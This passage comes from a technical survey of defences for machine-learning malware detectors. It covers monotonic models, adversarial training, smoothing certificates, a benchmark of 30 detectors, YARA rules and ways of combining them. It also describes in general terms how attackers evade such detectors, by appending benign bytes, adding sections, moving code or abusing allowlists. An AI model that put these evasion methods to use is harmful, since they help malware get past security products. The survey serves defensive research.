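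Since the features cause most of the trouble, Gimenez and colleagues asked which features a robust detector needs. Their first proposition is the argument at the start of this section, that a detector is robust if its model is monotonic and the attacker's changes can't lower any feature. Their second is a converse: any detector that is robust against a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic model on some transformed version of its features.

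If a robust detector with good accuracy exists, a monotonic model can in principle match it, given the right features. But the proof constructs those features by ranking files according to the robust detector's own output, so it doesn't help anyone who hasn't already found such a detector. The construction also can't match an ordinary model whose accuracy depends on fragile evidence.

ERDALT, the researchers' neural network, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Take a change T to a program P and record its effect on the features:

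δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

Suppose a malware author replaces a call to Windows function A with a call to an equivalent function B. The count of A falls by 1 and the count of B rises by 1. Neither count is safe for a monotonic model that treats both as suspicious, because the swap lowers the score if A has the larger weight. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotonic model can use it safely.

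ERDALT's first layer, L, computes such weighted sums. Training penalizes the layer whenever a recorded change δ lowers one of its outputs, so that it moves toward

L(δ) ≥ 0

for every change in the examples. A second penalty encourages the layer to leave features separate unless there is something to gain from combining them. A monotonic network on top turns the sums into a score, and the whole system trains together. Features that the layer can't make safe, or that don't help to identify malware, tend to drop out.

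The third proposition gives the conditions for a guarantee. Suppose that the possible changes have a finite number of effects δ₁, δ₂ and so on, that the defender knows all of them during training, and that L(δ) ≥ 0 for each one. Because L only computes weighted sums, the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects:

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … ≥ 0

No sequence of changes can then lower any input to the monotonic network, so none can lower the score.

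EMBER's features don't meet the first condition. Adding 10,000 zero bytes halves the share of every other byte value in a 10,000-byte file but lowers those shares by only about 1% in a million-byte file. The effect depends on the file, so there is no short list of effects to learn. The defender also can't know every change an attacker will invent. For these reasons the researchers call ERDALT "empirically" robust and claim no guarantee for it in practice.

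They trained it with 1,033 altered programs and then removed its two parts in turn to see what each contributed.

| Version | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| First layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotonic constraint only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Both (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The learned first layer halved the number of files that evaded the network, from 36 to 18 out of 200. Adding the constraint to the learned features reduced the number to eight, though the constraint was harmful on EMBER's original features. The learned layer also raised the AUC, which suggests that some of the fragile features had hurt detection even without an attacker. It combined byte and string features that the researchers' simpler method had discarded, since that method keeps only features that no recorded attack lowered.

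ERDALT still did worse than a non-monotonic random forest trained on the features the simpler method kept, so in these tests, removing the fragile features mattered more than constraining the model.

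## Adversarial training and voting over pieces of a file

ERDALT uses examples of altered malware to learn which features an attacker can lower. Adversarial training uses such examples more directly, by adding them to the training data with the correct label. Smoothing, which does not train on attacks, has the model classify many pieces of a file, or many copies with parts removed, and takes the majority vote. Researchers developed adversarial training and smoothing for image recognition and later adapted them to malware, mostly for networks that read raw bytes.

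### Training on altered malware

In ordinary training, the model scores a batch of files and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Adversarial training adds a step before each adjustment. A program alters some of the files so as to mislead the current model as much as possible without breaking them, and the model then learns from originals and altered files together. For each file, training tries to reduce

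λ max L(f(x′), y) + (1 − λ) L(f(x), y)

Here x is the original file, x′ is any altered version the attacker could make, y is the correct label, f is the model, L measures its error, and λ, usually 0.5, sets the balance between original and altered files. The program has to keep producing new altered files because the old ones may no longer mislead the adjusted model.

Early work on adversarial training altered lists of features, which is quick. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) trained a network this way on yes-or-no features. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defenses against twelve attacks and found that adversarial training was the only defense borrowed from image recognition that worked well.

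Altering real programs takes far longer. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, started with a MalConv network that had already learned from a collection of about 278,000 Windows programs. They used three kinds of alteration: swapping instructions for equivalent ones, moving blocks of code and filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and appending bytes to the end of the file. Each batch had four original files and four altered ones. A full instruction-swapping attack took 4,424 seconds per file on average, and one pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches:

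4,424 s × 4 × 55,000 ≈ 31 years

The researchers stopped each code attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200, fixed slow parts of the software, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on thirteen servers. One pass then took one to ten days.

The tests used 100 malicious files and an attacker who knew the whole network and had up to 200 rounds. The threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, and at that rate the original network detected 96% of unaltered malware.

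| Alteration | Evaded the original network | Evaded a network trained on that alteration | That training's detection of unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped instructions | 26% | 6% | About 95% |
| Moved code | 90% | 5% | About 95% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 30% | About 90% |

The altered training files had to be designed to mislead the network. When the network was trained on files with code moved at random, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% when it was trained on misleading files. But the alterations didn't have to be as strong as possible. Training with a single round of code-moving per file lowered the success rate of the 200-round attack from 90% to 30%, and ten rounds lowered it to 9%.

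Training on stronger adversarial files could also do harm. When the researchers included files with up to 5% extra bytes at the end, the network's detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%.

### Alterations that the training left out

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, so its value depends on how far the protection extends beyond the training examples. Networks trained on files that an alteration had enlarged by 1% resisted the same kind of alteration at 5% about as well as networks trained on the larger changes.

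Training against one kind of alteration protected much less reliably against others. The network trained on swapped instructions still missed between 57% and 88% of malware with moved code, depending on how much the file could grow. Training on all three alterations produced a more balanced network. Lucas and colleagues then attacked it with alterations it had not been trained on, such as renaming and adding sections. It detected 49% of the altered malware, against 23% for the original network.

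*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method that also worked better. Its GreedyBlock training finds the parts of a file that influence the network most and overwrites them with one to five blocks of misleading bytes. The file no longer runs, but the network can still learn from it, and not having to keep the program working saves time. The method also blanks out random inputs during training so that the network can't depend on a few bytes.

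The table gives the share of the 100 malicious files that the network still detected under whichever attack worked best against it. The computing times for the older methods are the researchers' estimates.

| Training | Robustness to the strongest attack | Detection of unaltered malware | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 96% | |
| Swapped instructions | 6% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 29% | 93% | 117 days |
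| Appended bytes | 20% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 67% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 83% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock was robust even though its training contained none of the three attacks in complete form. But the 83% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained 375 versions with different settings and reported the one that did best against the test attacks. The attacks also couldn't make a file grow by more than 5%, so the table doesn't cover the much larger additions that real attackers can make.

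In tests by Gimenez and colleagues, adversarial training also worked well for tree-based models using EMBER features, but the attacks tested were similar to those in the training data.

### Voting over thinned copies

Smoothing can give a guarantee that adversarial training can't. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each byte of a file at random with a high probability, such as 99.5%. For the 33,334-byte example program, that leaves about 167 bytes in their original order. A version of MalConv trained on such remnants classifies many remnants of a file, and the file gets the most common verdict.

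A certificate is a guarantee, for one particular file, that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict. The reasoning is easiest to follow for an attacker who overwrites r bytes. If p is the probability that a byte is deleted, then all r changed bytes disappear from a copy with probability pʳ. Such a copy could equally well have come from the original file. Even if every other copy changed its vote, a malicious share of m could fall no lower than

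m − (1 − pʳ)

The verdict therefore holds as long as this is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the attacker can also add and delete bytes.

With p = 0.995, the limit is 138 bytes if the vote is unanimous and 101 bytes if 90% of the copies vote malicious. The limit does not grow with file size, so even the most obvious malware has a certificate for only 138 bytes. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raises the median limit to 688 bytes but lowers accuracy on unaltered files from 96.5% to 83.7%.

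Nobody can try every possible deletion, so the software estimates the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability. The certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so a malicious file that the network misses by a wide margin can be certified as benign. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies against changes up to a given size. For RS-Del it was 91% at 128 bytes.

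Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5% on one collection. On another, drawn from VirusTotal, it fell from 98.9% to 86.9% even with the milder setting of 99% deletion, which gave a median certificate of 68 bytes. A vendor can improve the tradeoff between accuracy and certificate size by lowering the threshold for calling a file malicious, since attackers have little reason to make benign files look malicious. On the first collection, this raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy.

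Huang and colleagues argue that 128 bytes is meaningful because 83% of the matches from a set of YARA rules they ran depended on fewer bytes. This comparison is more relevant to how easily signatures break than to attacks on models, which usually change thousands of bytes. The median certificate of 137 bytes was only 0.06% of the file's size. Gimenez and colleagues reject guarantees for such small changes as unrealistic for malware.

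RS-Del offered some protection beyond its certificates. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without a limit on size, and the smoothed network resisted four of them better than ordinary MalConv did.

### Voting over pieces

Attackers usually add material in a few continuous blocks, whereas random deletion removes content evenly across the whole file. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) cut the file into pieces of equal length, between 512 and 4,096 bytes. A network trained on single pieces classifies each one separately. The file gets the majority label, and a tie counts as malicious.

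Suppose a malicious file has ten pieces, of which eight get a malicious vote.

| What the attacker does | Malicious votes | Benign votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | Malicious |
| Adds five benign pieces | 8 | 7 | Malicious |
| Adds six | 8 | 8 | Malicious |
| Adds seven | 8 | 9 | Benign |
| Overwrites three malicious pieces | 5 | 5 | Malicious |
| Overwrites four | 4 | 6 | Benign |

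Overwriting a piece is worth twice as much to the attacker as adding one, because it removes a malicious vote and creates a benign one. The certificate follows from the same counting. If M pieces vote malicious and B vote benign, the verdict is safe against additions that affect up to Δ pieces when

M ≥ B + Δ

and against overwriting when M ≥ B + 2Δ. To be safe, Gibert and colleagues calculate Δ as the number of pieces that the attacker's material would fill, plus one in case it straddles a boundary. With pieces of 512 bytes, the file in the example has a certificate for up to 2,560 added bytes. No sampling is involved, because the network judges every piece, so this certificate is exact.

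A new section in the middle of a file would shift everything after it and change the content of every later piece. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding the headers and each section with zeros until the length of each is a multiple of the piece size. The original sections then produce the same pieces wherever they end up in the file.

The certificates are much larger than those of RS-Del, but they also have an upper limit. Even if every piece of a file is classified as malicious, an attacker can win the vote by adding slightly more benign pieces than the file originally had. For one of the better networks, certified accuracy was 95.5% when the attacker could add 10% of the file's size, 87.5% at 50%, 48.0% at 90%, and zero at 100%.

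Within that range, voting over pieces of a file held up well. Gibert and colleagues put 10,000 misleading bytes at the end of 500 malicious files and in the unused space between sections. Detection by ordinary MalConv fell from 94.2% to 85.0%, and by MalConv with random deletion from 97.8% to 73.8%. With voting over 512-byte pieces, it fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%. No file in the study was larger than one megabyte.

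Voting gives every piece the same weight, so even without an attack on the model it can miss a small malicious component hidden in a large legitimate installer, where most pieces are benign. The monotonic models of the previous section resist any amount of added material but offer no protection when an alteration lowers a feature. A voting certificate covers both added and overwritten bytes, but only up to a fixed amount.

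Work on such guarantees continues. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a classifier with its smoothed version on clean files and under synthetic noise. Synthetic noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack.

### Thirty detectors on the same files

Researchers had tested these defenses on different files and against different attacks, so their results were hard to compare. For *EXE-Bench*, published in July 2026, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data. One was a set of decision trees on EMBER features. Five were networks that read a file's bytes directly, including MalConv and BBDnn, which reads only the first 102,400 bytes. The other 24 were voting versions of four of those networks, six for each. Two of the six used random deletion or blanking, and the other four cut the file into pieces in different ways.

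The training files came from the 2017 EMBER collection, of which the researchers could still obtain about 750,000. They kept a tenth of these for testing and rated every detector from 0 to 1 on four measures:

- **Performance at release.** This is the F1 score on the test files from the 2017 collection.
- **Performance over time.** This is the average F1 score on files dated from 2019 to 2022, in ten periods of four months.
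- **Robustness.** This is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes.
- **Speed.** This is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average number of seconds per file on an ordinary processor.

The overall score is the plain average of the four. The table shows eight of the 30 detectors.

| Detector | Overall | At release | Over time | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
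| Trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size pieces | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| MalConv, fixed number of pieces | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| File read as an image | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
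| MalConv, random deletion | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

At release, MalConv and the trees were equally good. The other measures separated them clearly.

**Robustness.** The attacks rewrote the old DOS header, inserted up to 4,096 bytes before the first section, or added up to 50 sections from benign programs. All six voting versions of MalConv scored 0.14 or lower, compared with 0.18 for plain MalConv. Voting also weakened BBDnn. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this happens because a piece filled with code or data from a legitimate program looks benign when classified on its own. Voting helped the other two networks, but neither scored above 0.19.

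The comparison gave the voting detectors an advantage. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers tested them only on malware altered to fool other models. An attacker who targeted the voting detectors would probably evade them more often.

These results are compatible with those of Gibert and colleagues. The benchmark's attacks add as much as several megabytes to a file, and the measure gives every additional byte the same weight, so most of the score depends on very large additions. A detector that withstands 10,000 bytes but fails at a million gets a score close to zero. The benchmark's fixed-size pieces were also much longer, 32,768 bytes in the researchers' example. At that length, the 33,334-byte example program would be divided into only two pieces. Ponte and colleagues could not measure the certificates because random deletion would have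 needed about 4,000 copies of each file.

The two best scores also call for some caution. BBDnn may be robust partly because it stops reading before it reaches many of the added sections. The trees' 0.80 covers only the benchmark's own alterations to programs that weren't packed. None of the attacks appended data to the end of a file. That change made the trees of Abusnaina and colleagues miss almost all malware, although those trees were trained on far fewer files.

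**Drift.** The measure of performance over time weights each period by its number of files:

T = Σ (|Sᵢ| / |D|) F1ᵢ

where |Sᵢ| is the number of files in period i, |D| is the total, and F1ᵢ is the detector's score in that period. Without the weights, a period with two files would count as much as one with a hundred. But they also tie the result closely to one period, because about 18,900 of the roughly 43,500 dated files come from early 2022.

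Unlike a vendor's model, these detectors were not retrained between 2017 and 2022, so their scores show how quickly a model loses accuracy without updates. The trees kept the most accuracy, with a score of 0.78, while MalConv fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues think that headers and lists of imported functions change less over the years than the bytes of code and data do. The scores of the best six detectors rose and fell from period to period instead of declining steadily. Some of that variation may be noise, since the dates come from the files themselves and malware authors can fake them. The later files also came from a different collection, so some of the drop from the first measure to the second may be unrelated to time.

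### How much the speed measure matters

Random deletion makes a detector slow because the network must classify 100 copies of each file. BBDnn with random deletion takes about three seconds per file, which gives it a speed score of 0.05, while the trees take 0.14 seconds. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the average, this detector rose from 22nd place to 4th. Leaving out performance over time moved no detector by more than six places.

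Three seconds is a long time if a product checks every program before it starts, but it matters less if the product uses the slow model only on the few files that a faster model can't classify confidently. The benchmark's website lets readers change the weights to suit their own case. Voting over pieces takes much less time. Half of the voting versions were at least as fast as the plain networks, and the slowest took about 0.4 seconds per file, but all of them ranked below the trees and plain BBDnn.

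The trees still rank first without the speed measure, but their narrow lead over BBDnn depends on drift. Without the drift measure, BBDnn averages 0.91 on the other three measures and the trees average 0.89. A vendor that retrains often therefore has less reason to prefer the trees on these figures alone.

Ponte and colleagues left out adversarial training because it takes too long and because the software for the attacks was incomplete or unavailable. The fastest earlier method they found needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, half as many as in their own training set. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether GreedyBlock would have closed the gap between MalConv and the trees, or whether it would still have worked against additions of several megabytes.

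## Signatures and heuristics as a backup

The defenses described so far try to make the model harder to fool. Vendors also run checks that don't depend on the model, which may catch files that fool it. After the Cylance bypass, CERT/CC recommended keeping such checks. Ponte and colleagues note in their work on OBELISK that Apple, Bitdefender, Microsoft and CrowdStrike document signature matching in their products.

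### Four kinds of rule for one program

Suppose an analyst is studying a small program that copies the passwords saved in a web browser and sends them to a server.

The analyst can write a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies this program. The narrowest kind is a cryptographic hash, a number calculated from all of a file's bytes, so changing any byte changes the hash. A fuzzy hash gives similar files similar values. *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Lockett, 2021) compares both with YARA rules, which are more flexible. A YARA rule lists patterns of bytes or text and a condition, such as "at least two of these three". For this program, the patterns might be short pieces of the code that collects the passwords.

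A heuristic describes a suspicious trait that many malicious programs share. It might flag any unsigned program that imports both the Windows function for decrypting saved passwords and functions for sending data. A behavior rule covers what a program does while it runs. It might block any program other than the browser that opens the browser's password file and then contacts an unfamiliar server. An allowlist identifies programs to permit. It could hold the hash of the real browser, which also opens the password file and contacts servers.

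| What the attacker does | Hash | Code pattern | Heuristic | Behavior rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appends text from a benign program | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Rebuilds the program with small changes | Fails | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Packs the program | Fails | Fails | Usually fails | Holds |
| Finds another way to get the passwords | Fails | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Rules that survive more changes also match more benign software. A legitimate password manager that imports passwords from the browser would set off both the heuristic and the behavior rule. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) tested public rules on malware and about 2,000 benign files. A rule that matched any text resembling base64, a common way of writing data as characters, raised 1,337 false alarms, while one that looked for particular code bytes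 and checked the file's structure raised none.

### What a backup adds

The argument for a backup is that its errors differ from the model's. If rules detect a share r of malware and the model a share m, and the errors of one have nothing to do with the errors of the other, then together they detect

1 − (1 − r)(1 − m)

With r = 34% and m = 80%, the rules and the model together detect 1 − 0.66 × 0.20 = 86.8%. If attackers add benign content until the model detects only 20%, but the rules' patterns remain in place, the two together detect 1 − 0.66 × 0.80 = 47.2%. The rules contribute 6.8 percentage points in the first case and 27.2 in the second.

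If the errors are related, the formula becomes r + m − b, where b is the share of malware that both detect. At worst, this overlap is as large as possible, and the total is 80% before the manipulation and 34% after it, which is still better than the model's 20%. At best, the overlap is as small as possible, and the totals are 100% and 54%.

### Overlapping errors

The SLIFER tests by Ponte and colleagues provide a check on the assumption of independence. On the 2022 files, the YARA rules alone detected 34% of the malware, MalConv 74% and the decision trees 75%. Independent errors would give

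1 − 0.66 × 0.26 × 0.25 = 95.7%

The three together detected 88% of the malware, so they missed nearly three times as much as the formula predicts. The combination wrongly flagged 5.8% of benign files, and the three false positive rates add up to 6.0%, so the false alarms hardly overlapped. On the older files, where the rules detected only 15%, the three together detected 94%, compared with the 98.3% the formula predicts.

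These results don't show how much of the overlap involves the rules. Both models were trained on the EMBER collection, so they may have mostly the same blind spots.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple antimissile program from one specification, without discussing it among themselves. In a million tests, six versions never failed and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes at the hard points of a problem. Packed malware is similarly hard for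 both code patterns and static models, so both may miss the same files.

Antivirus products also miss some of the same files. In *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs*, a 2015 paper, three products detected 88%, 95% and 90% of a set of malware. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed 0.06% of the set, but they missed 2%. This may be partly because vendors copy each other. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study in which many products' detections followed those of a leading product. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites another in which six products gave nearly identical labels to 98% of the files.

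A check that uses different evidence can do better. In the 2015 tests, a detector that analyzed logs of program behavior caught about 80% of the malware that all three products had missed, although vendors may disagree about whether some of those files were malware.

Combining signature engines can also work well. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, submitted 1,599 malicious files from 2008 to the signature engines of 32 antivirus products every day for up to 30 days. No single engine detected every file every time, but among the best 26 engines, 25% of the pairs and 52% of the groups of three together did. The study did not measure false alarms, which usually increase with each added engine.

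A vendor's own rules may add more than the formula predicts. According to *Living off the Analyst* (2024), analysts often write signatures for current threats that the general detector misses. These rules overlap with the model's detections less than rules written without regard to the model. Researchers usually have only public rules, so their tests may understate what a vendor gains.

### A test with 2,700 public rules

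Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, examined what signature rules contribute. They collected about 2,700 YARA rules from public repositories and made an allowlist from the hashes of 2,648 Windows system files. Their main collection had 76,506 malicious and 41,952 benign files, a tenth of which they kept for testing. Most of the malware in it dated from January 2022 or earlier. They also used 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files collected in April 2022.

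| Files | Malware detected by the rules | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main collection, training part | 24% | 0.94% |
| Main collection, test part | 23% | 0.96% |
| April 2022 | 34% | 0.89% |

The higher rate on later malware does not show that the rules keep working on new threats. The researchers had gathered SLIFER's 2,700 rules from the same repositories up to November 2023. If the 2025 set is similar, analysts may have written some of its rules after seeing this malware.

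The false alarms came from legitimate Python installers, from files that fewer than five antivirus products had flagged, and from "grayware", unwanted programs that are not clearly malicious. Some of them are disputes about whether a file should be labeled malicious. But a vendor can't reduce the false alarms by adjusting a threshold, because a rule either matches a file or doesn't. Even if the model never raised an alarm, the combined detector would wrongly flag about 0.9% of benign files.

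Ponte and colleagues then asked whether the model needs to learn from files the rules already classify. They removed 16,329 malicious files that matched a rule and the 2,648 Windows files on the allowlist, then trained boosted trees and a support vector machine on the rest. A support vector machine separates the two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. At a 1% false positive rate, the rules and the new trees together detected more of the April malware than trees trained on all the files and used without rules, and about as much of the test malware from the main collection. The support vector machine gave similar results at a slightly higher false positive rate. Only models used without rules could operate below a false positive rate of about 0.9%, because the rules alone exceeded it.

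The combined detectors were also more robust when an automated attack added 10 to 50 sections from benign programs. This was probably because of the rules, which the ordinary models lacked, rather than the smaller training set. In the later OBELISK tests, every version had rules, and training on less data did not improve robustness.

### Benign content that sets off a rule

Some of the protection that signatures and heuristics provide against manipulated files was intended. Adding sections to a file leaves its original code in place, so a file that matched a rule before the change usually still matches it.

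Adding 10 or 20 sections lowered the combined detectors' detection rate or left it about the same, but adding 30 or 50 sections from one source accidentally raised it. The larger sets included sections from a benign telemetry program, which reports usage data to its maker. A rule for detecting disguised text typical of malware had an exception for this program. The attack copied only fragments of the program into malware, so the exception did not apply and the rule matched every time.

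The SLIFER tests had similar accidents. Twenty malicious files matched a rule only after the attack. In one case, a component that normally appears once in a program appeared many times. Other added sections came from benign programs built with a scripting tool or an obfuscator that malware authors also use. One supposedly benign source program may have been malicious.

An attacker could avoid some of these matches by discarding any source program that the rules flag. That would not have worked with the telemetry program, because the complete program triggered no rules. To foresee the match, the attacker would have had to test the parts of each rule's condition separately and in combination. Still, a defender can't rely on these accidental matches, since they depend on which programs the attacker copies from.

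### The price in false alarms

The public rules have a false positive rate of 0.89%, so on their own they would cause 8,900 false alarms per million benign files. The table is for the company from the first section, which encounters a million benign files and a thousand malicious ones, with Anderson and Roth's model set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The combined figures assume that the model and the rules detect malware independently. They also assume that the two raise false alarms on different files, which was nearly the case in the SLIFER tests.

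| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | Malware caught if manipulation cuts the model to 20% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 930 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Rules alone | 340 | 340 | 8,900 |
| Both | 954 | 472 | 9,900 |

When files are not manipulated, the rules catch 24 more malicious files, with about 370 false alarms for each. Lowering the model's threshold to a 1% false positive rate would catch 982 more with the same number of false alarms. When files are manipulated, the rules catch 272 more, with about 33 false alarms for each. Whether these rules are worth having therefore depends on how much of the malware attackers have altered to fool the model.

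A vendor can choose better rules. For OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues kept only 236 public rules, none of which had matched a benign file in the training data. These correctly classified about 13% of the test files with almost no false alarms. Nearly all of those files must have been malicious, since the allowlist covered only Windows system files. The rules therefore probably caught a quarter or more of the malware. Careful selection avoids most false alarms and keeps much of the benefit, at least until attackers learn which rules the product uses.

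Another option is to use rule matches as model features, so that training determines how much each match counts. *Living off the Analyst* proposes extracting features from analysts' rules in this way. The detector then again has an adjustable threshold, but added benign content can outweigh a match, as it can any other feature, unless the model is monotonic.

### Lists that overrule the model

An allowlist backs up the model and the rules by clearing benign files they wrongly flag, but it can also overrule a correct detection. Suppose a list covers 90% of the benign files that would set off alarms and, through some flaw, 5% of the malware. The 9,900 false alarms in the table fall to 990, and the 954 detections fall to 906. This trade-off looks good only until attackers discover the flaw, because they will then try to use it for all their malware.

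Exact hashes are very safe, because an attacker can't in practice build a malicious file with the same cryptographic hash as a Windows component, but they cover few files. The 2,648 hashes in the 2025 study matched 249 of the 4,162 benign files in the main test and none of the 10,000 from April 2022. They didn't help with the Python installers, where help was most needed.

Every software update brings files with new hashes, so vendors have a reason to use broader criteria, such as a trusted signer or, as in Cylance's exemption list, similarity to a known program. Broader criteria are easier for malware to meet. Attackers can also try to edit the list. Microsoft reports blocking malware that tried to add itself to the antivirus program's exclusions.

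### Stopping a program that has started

Behavior rules can still catch a malicious file that has passed every check on its contents. Injecting benign content does little to evade them, because the added content doesn't run. In the SLIFER tests, the model that judged emulated behavior detected 47% of a group of malicious files and 45% of the same files with benign sections added. This small difference may have little to do with the added content, since the emulator gave some files different results on repeated runs. Both rates are low mostly because of files that the emulator couldn't run. Endpoints avoid this problem because the program runs on real Windows.

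Many behaviors are ambiguous, however. Malware often installs a Windows service so that it restarts after a reboot, but so do many legitimate programs. Microsoft's product, as described around 2019, therefore combined fixed triggers with learned models. Software on the endpoint watched for more than 500 attack techniques. When a program used one, the endpoint sent Microsoft's servers a record of the program's actions and of the other programs involved. Models there classified the whole sequence, and the endpoint blocked the program if the result was malicious. Microsoft says this took milliseconds.

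Its main example is an attack that July on 100 organizations, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Portugal. The attackers sent emails with a document attached. One email asked a supplier of pharmaceutical ingredients for a quote on something it probably made. The attached document contained no malicious code but loaded a second document from a hacked website. That document used an old flaw in Microsoft's Equation Editor to install Lokibot, which steals passwords.

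Microsoft's models detected the unusual behavior that followed the exploit, and the endpoints blocked the attack. They could also stop it at its next step, process hollowing, in which malware starts a legitimate program and replaces its contents in memory. A scan of the attached document alone would have found little that was suspicious.

This is the vendor's own account, and it omits the false positive rate and the number of similar attacks that got through. Behavior blocking also acts only after hostile code has begun to run, so a program that encrypts files may damage some of them before its behavior looks suspicious enough to block.

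### Whether signatures are outdated

Critics argue that signatures always come after the malware, and that attackers can change files faster than analysts can write rules. Public rules do often arrive late. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories and found only about 94,400 distinct ones. Repositories that copied a rule did so a median of 4.2 years after it was first published.

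The first public rule for a threat came quickly when the threat was in the news:

| Malware | Days from disclosure to first public rule |
|---|---|
| WannaCry, ransomware | 0 |
| Sunburst, a backdoor spread through a software update | 2 |
| BlackCat, ransomware | 79 |
| Emotet, which installs other malware | 1,236 |
| QakBot, a banking trojan that later installed other malware | 4,589 |

These figures are a good reason not to copy public rules in bulk. They are weaker evidence against a vendor's own signatures, which the study did not cover. The researchers found no delay in the public collection that the security company ReversingLabs maintains. The 4.2-year figure also measures how late copies appear, and an old rule can still match the malware it describes.

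The objection matters less for a backup than for a product's main detector. A lot of altered malware is a known program with benign content added, so a signature for the original code can still match, even if the signature is years old. A new malware family has no signature yet, so the product has to rely on the model, heuristics and behavior rules.

Old signatures need upkeep. Bishop and colleagues found many cases where an engine detected a file one day and missed it later, possibly because the vendor had deleted a signature. Deleting signatures reduces false alarms and scanning time but also lets attackers reuse old malware.

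*AutoPYara* (2026) automatically generates YARA rules for groups of related malicious files. For one group of 613 files, it produced a rule that requires five short byte patterns, at least four of which each occur in 612 or 613 of the files. A rule from an older generator, AutoYara, matched 515 of the files. Several of the new rule's patterns appear to contain memory addresses, which usually change when someone rebuilds a program, so the next version of the malware may need a new rule.

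## Combining the layers into one verdict

A product that checks a file with signatures, a static model and a behavior model can get three different results, but it has to either block the file or let it run. Vendors combine the results in three main ways. The simplest is to block the file if any check raises an alarm. Another is to run the checks in sequence, with each passing on only the files it can't decide. The third, stacking, trains a further model on examples to learn how much weight to give each check. Any of these methods can catch more altered malware than the best single check, but can also do worse.

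### Any alarm, or a vote

Blocking on any alarm adds up the false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 1% of benign files and their errors are unrelated, together they flag

1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

To bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1%, each check must be set to about 0.33%, which makes it detect less malware. In the SLIFER tests by Ponte and colleagues, stopping at the first alarm caught more of the 2022 malware than the trees alone, but caused over 20 times as many false alarms.

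A product can instead require two or more alarms. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, compared three such rules on 606 malicious and 101 benign files. They used MalConv, a random forest trained on some of EMBER's features, and a fuzzy hash that compared each file with a database. They also altered the malware by moving or rewriting its code, targeting one detector at a time. The last three columns show how much of the altered malware each rule still detected.

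| Rule | Unaltered malware detected | Benign files flagged | Altered to fool MalConv | Altered to fool the forest | Altered to fool the fuzzy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 100% | 39.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| At least two | 94.4% | 0.99% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 54.3% |
| All three | 54.1% | 0% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |

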